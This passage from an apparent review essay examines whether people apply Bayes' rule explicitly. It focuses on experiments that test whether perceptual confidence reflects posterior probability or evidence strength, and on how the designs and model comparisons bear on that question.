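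The criterion excludes some models that their designers built as Bayesian. These include sampling models that produce an answer by drawing cases, without calculating a posterior. They also include amortised inference, in which a system learns to go directly from the data to the answer instead of working out each case afresh, and predictive coding, in which a network adjusts its guess about the world until the guess predicts its sensory input. Heuristics such as take-the-best do not qualify either, although they are equivalent to Bayesian inference with extreme priors. Xue and Rahnev do not deny that all of these may be Bayesian at the computational level.

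They chose this criterion because looser ones, such as representing uncertainty or being rational in some sense, admit too many models. Some cases look doubtful, though they call the criterion unambiguous. A particle filter, for example, multiplies a prior by a likelihood for every option it considers but never calculates the whole posterior. Whether that counts as applying Bayes' rule depends on how much of the problem the rule has to cover.

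To test the hypothesis that people use Bayes' rule, researchers fit several models to people's responses and check whether the best-fitting model uses the rule. Suppose people judge whether a flash belongs to category A or B. One model calculates the posterior for each category, and another compares the strength of the evidence with a threshold. With only one condition, the threshold model can give the same answers as the first by placing its threshold where the posteriors are equal. Xue and Rahnev accept that such data would neither support nor count against the hypothesis.

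Their remedy is to vary several things at once in a simple task. People would judge the tilt of a striped patch under four priors, four sets of payoffs and four levels of contrast, for 64 conditions in all. They think memory for real events is too complicated for such a test because too many models are possible, and that judging tilt at only one contrast is too simple.

The formula for the ideal lean shows why 64 conditions would help. If people believe the priors and payoffs they are given, the four values of d′, one for each contrast, determine all 64 thresholds. If they distort the priors and payoffs, an explicit-Bayes model needs at most 12 numbers. A model in which people ignore contrast needs 16 thresholds, one for each pairing of a prior with a set of payoffs, and a model with a separate threshold for every condition needs 64. If a model with only 4 or 12 numbers predicted the data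 well, that would be some evidence for it.

Researchers could also use the design for a transfer test, training people on ten conditions that vary only one of the three factors at a time and then testing them on the other 54 without feedback.

The result always depends on which models the researchers compare. Xue and Rahnev say that the hypothesis fails for a task if the best model in a given set does not use Bayes' rule. A defender can respond by adding another explicit-Bayes model to the set, but that model should then have to predict data it was not built to fit.

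### Confidence in what people see

Xue and Rahnev think confidence is especially useful for testing Bayesian claims about mental processes, because experimenters often ask people, in effect, for the probability that their answer is right. According to the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, people's confidence is the posterior probability of the answer they chose.

Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, tested this hypothesis in a task with three possible answers. People saw three clouds of coloured dots and one black dot. They imagined looking down on three groups of people in coloured shirts, said which group the black dot belonged to, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Li and Ma compared three main models, all of which first calculate the posterior probabilities by Bayes' rule, with some random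 error. In the first, confidence depends on the highest probability, as the hypothesis says. In the second, it depends on the gap between the two highest probabilities, and in the third, on the uncertainty of the whole distribution.

If three possible answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the best answer is only slightly more probable than the next. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, it is much more probable. The Bayesian confidence hypothesis predicts equal confidence in both cases, while the gap model predicts more confidence in the second. The gap model fitted best in all three experiments.

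This result counts against the Bayesian confidence hypothesis but not against explicit Bayes, since the winning model applies Bayes' rule. Models that never calculated a posterior did no better than the gap model in any experiment, although one tied with it in one experiment. Li and Ma suggest that using the gap could make sense if people know that their own calculations are noisy, because the gap may then reflect how likely they are to have chosen the best available option, rather than how likely they are to be right.

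Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, used only two answers and varied the difficulty. People judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right and rated their confidence. Under the Bayesian hypothesis, confidence depends on the odds that the answer is right, which are e^(d′ × evidence). Because d′ is higher when the patch is clearer, the same evidence should then make people more confident. In the rival model, people base their confidence directly on the strength of the evidence. The table gives Xue and colleagues' illustration.

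| Difficulty | Odds of being right when the evidence is 1 | Evidence needed for odds of 2.7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (d′ = 0.5) | 1.6 to 1 | 2 |
| Medium (d′ = 1) | 2.7 to 1 | 1 |
| Easy (d′ = 2) | 7.4 to 1 | 0.5 |

If people report probabilities, the evidence they require for a rating of, say, 5 should change between hard and easy patches, while the odds stay the same. If they report the strength of the evidence, the reverse should hold. Xue and colleagues scored each kind of change, with 0 meaning no change. In the first experiment, a reanalysis of older data, the evidence people required hardly changed, scoring 0.09, while the log of the odds scored 0.44.

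The participants in that experiment had to work out the difficulty for themselves, so perhaps they could not calculate the odds. In the second experiment, a cue indicated the difficulty before each patch, and people practised with feedback. The scores were 0.17 and 0.46. In the third, the difficulty stayed the same for 120 trials at a time, with feedback on each one, and the scores were 0.19 and 0.51.

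Xue and colleagues also fitted eight versions of each theory, which differed in whether people sometimes respond at random, whether their confidence has extra noise, and whether they treat left and right alike. The evidence model beat the Bayesian model in all eight pairs in all three experiments. The table gives the gaps in the Akaike information criterion (AIC), added up over participants. AIC, the usual measure for such comparisons, scores how badly a model fits, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter.

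| Experiment | People | Trials each | AIC gap against Bayesian confidence | How much more probable the better model made each response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Ma, 1 | 13 | 336 | 391 | 4.6% |
| Li and Ma, 2 | 11 | 480 | 541 | 5.3% |
| Li and Ma, 3 | 11 | 480 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Xue and colleagues, 1 | 20 | 2,800 | 2,122 | 1.9% |
| Xue and colleagues, 2 | 20 | 750 | 591 | 2.0% |
| Xue and colleagues, 3 | 20 | 720 | 361 | 1.3% |

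For Xue and colleagues, the gap is the average over the eight pairs. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that the gap fell so much between their first two experiments only because people completed fewer trials. Small advantages per response add up, so even in their third experiment, a typical gap of 18 points per person means that the person's data were about 8,000 times as probable under the better model. But the two theories predict nearly the same behaviour on most trials.

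Practice made people somewhat more Bayesian. In the third experiment, the gap halved from the first 60 trials of a run to the last 60. Between the first and second halves of the experiment, the score for the odds fell from 0.77 to 0.52, while the score for the evidence rose from 0.24 to 0.47. By the end, people were roughly midway between the two theories. A defender of the Bayesian model can reasonably point to this trend as a sign that something was keeping people from the ideal.

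Newer experiments in which people choose among more than two answers strengthen the case against Bayesian confidence. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2026), in *Probability versus Evidence*, asked people which of three to five coloured clouds had the most dots, and compared three models of confidence based on probability with three based on evidence. The model based on the gap between the two strongest pieces of evidence fit best in all three experiments, by at least 61, 303 and 2,110 AIC points. This contradicts Li and Ma's conclusion that confidence depends on the gap between probabilities.

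The most informative finding was that adding dots to every cloud while keeping the ratios the same made people more confident but no more accurate. None of the probability models could explain this. For an ideal reasoner who knows the task, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, so average confidence has to equal accuracy. Rahnev reviews many such mismatches in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*.

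In another recent experiment, Gunniya Prakash, Moon and Goris (2026, *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*) told people whether the tilts in a block of trials would be spread evenly or take only two values. A Bayesian model predicts that this information should strongly affect people's confidence but not their choices. Their choices matched the prediction, but their confidence did not respond to the information. Priors that people have held for longer may affect confidence, since *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence* reports that such priors make people more confident in evidence that agrees with them.

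There is some evidence for Bayesian confidence, though less of it. Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, compared Bayesian confidence with heuristics in a two-choice task. According to Xue and colleagues' 2024 paper, the Bayesian model won in one experiment and tied in the other. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, modelled monkeys that could bet on their decisions. Their model reproduced several known mismatches between confidence and accuracy by assuming that the monkeys did not know everything about the task. *Human visual motion perception shows hallmarks of Bayesian structural inference* found that people's confidence rose with the confidence a Bayesian model predicted. This last result is weak support, because stronger evidence usually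 means a better chance of being right, so someone who reports the strength of the evidence would produce much the same trend.

Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, found that people took account of how unreliable their view of a stimulus was, as a Bayesian must, but that simple non-Bayesian rules using this information fitted better than the Bayesian model. Li and Ma think their own result may differ because they showed the dots clearly, for as long as people liked, whereas Adler and Ma flashed faint stimuli for a twentieth of a second. If so, people may come closer to Bayes' rule when they don't have to estimate their own uncertainty from moment to moment.

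Xue and colleagues consider two ways a defender could adjust the Bayesian model to fit the 2024 results. She could suppose that people did not know how difficult each patch was, but people were told this in two of the experiments. Or she could suppose that people dislike giving high ratings to easy patches by exactly the amount needed to keep their required evidence constant. Xue and colleagues find both ideas unlikely, and the simpler theory fits without them. The results are also not just due to people being bad at putting probabilities into words, because Xue and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the speed of each answer as a measure of confidence instead of the ratings.

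### If people turn out not to use Bayes' rule

Xue and Rahnev concede that even if the explicit-Bayes hypothesis failed in one field after another, this would not refute computational-level Bayesian models. Researchers would instead regard them as abstract descriptions or as standards of good reasoning. The 2024 paper makes a similar concession, and even suggests that a person who never changes the evidence they require could count as a Bayesian with a severely limited ability or willingness to change it.

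The concession is correct for some failures. In the transfer test, people might match the ideal in both practice tasks but do badly when the tasks are combined. This would mean that they do not store priors and payoffs separately, but it would not count against the claim that they compute the ideal function in the tasks they have practised.

In the confidence experiments, by contrast, Xue and colleagues could tell the theories apart only because the theories predict different responses. Participants' ratings departed from those an ideal reasoner would give, and the ratings are part of what people compute. So the findings count against the claim that confidence is the probability of being right, even if a theorist makes that claim only at the computational level. A defender who blames the process for the departure needs separate evidence for that process, as with conservatism.

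She could also make a weaker claim. *Metaphysics of the Bayesian Mind* notes that rational analysis relies on the empirical premise that people perform at or near the optimum. Without that premise, a Bayesian model of confidence describes only an ideal reasoner, so no experiment on people could refute or support it. A defender who adopts the premise has to say how close people come to the optimum.

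One way to measure this is to let people bet on each answer, winning 100 points if they are right and losing 272 if they are wrong. A bet is then worth making only when the odds of being right are better than about 2.7 to 1. With equal numbers of the hard, medium and easy patches in the table, an ideal bettor makes about 21 points per patch. Someone who bets whenever the evidence exceeds 1, regardless of how clear the patch is, makes about 17, and no other single threshold does much better. On the hard patches this person loses 6 points on average, while the ideal bettor, who rarely bets on them, gains slightly. A defender who calls people nearly optimal should say in advance whether a shortfall of a fifth still counts as nearly optimal.

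A computational-level model also includes a claim about the problem people are solving. Perhaps participants treat a confidence rating as a report of how clearly they saw the patch. Experimenters could test this by paying them according to how closely their stated probabilities match how often they are right, so that giving an honest probability earns the most. If their ratings then followed the odds, the original model would have been right about what people can compute but wrong about the question they were answering in the unpaid task.

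Finally, the model is supposed to explain why people have the process they have. If people judge confidence by the strength of the evidence because this usually works well enough, they should abandon the habit where it regularly loses them points. The partial shift in the third experiment suggests that they might, but it took place over only 720 trials. Researchers could continue the training for weeks, with bets at stake. If the amount of evidence people required came to depend on difficulty as the ideal prescribes, the claim that they are adapted to the problem would have passed a serious test. If the shift stopped halfway, despite ample practice and good reasons to change, the claim would be false for this task, whatever algorithm people use.
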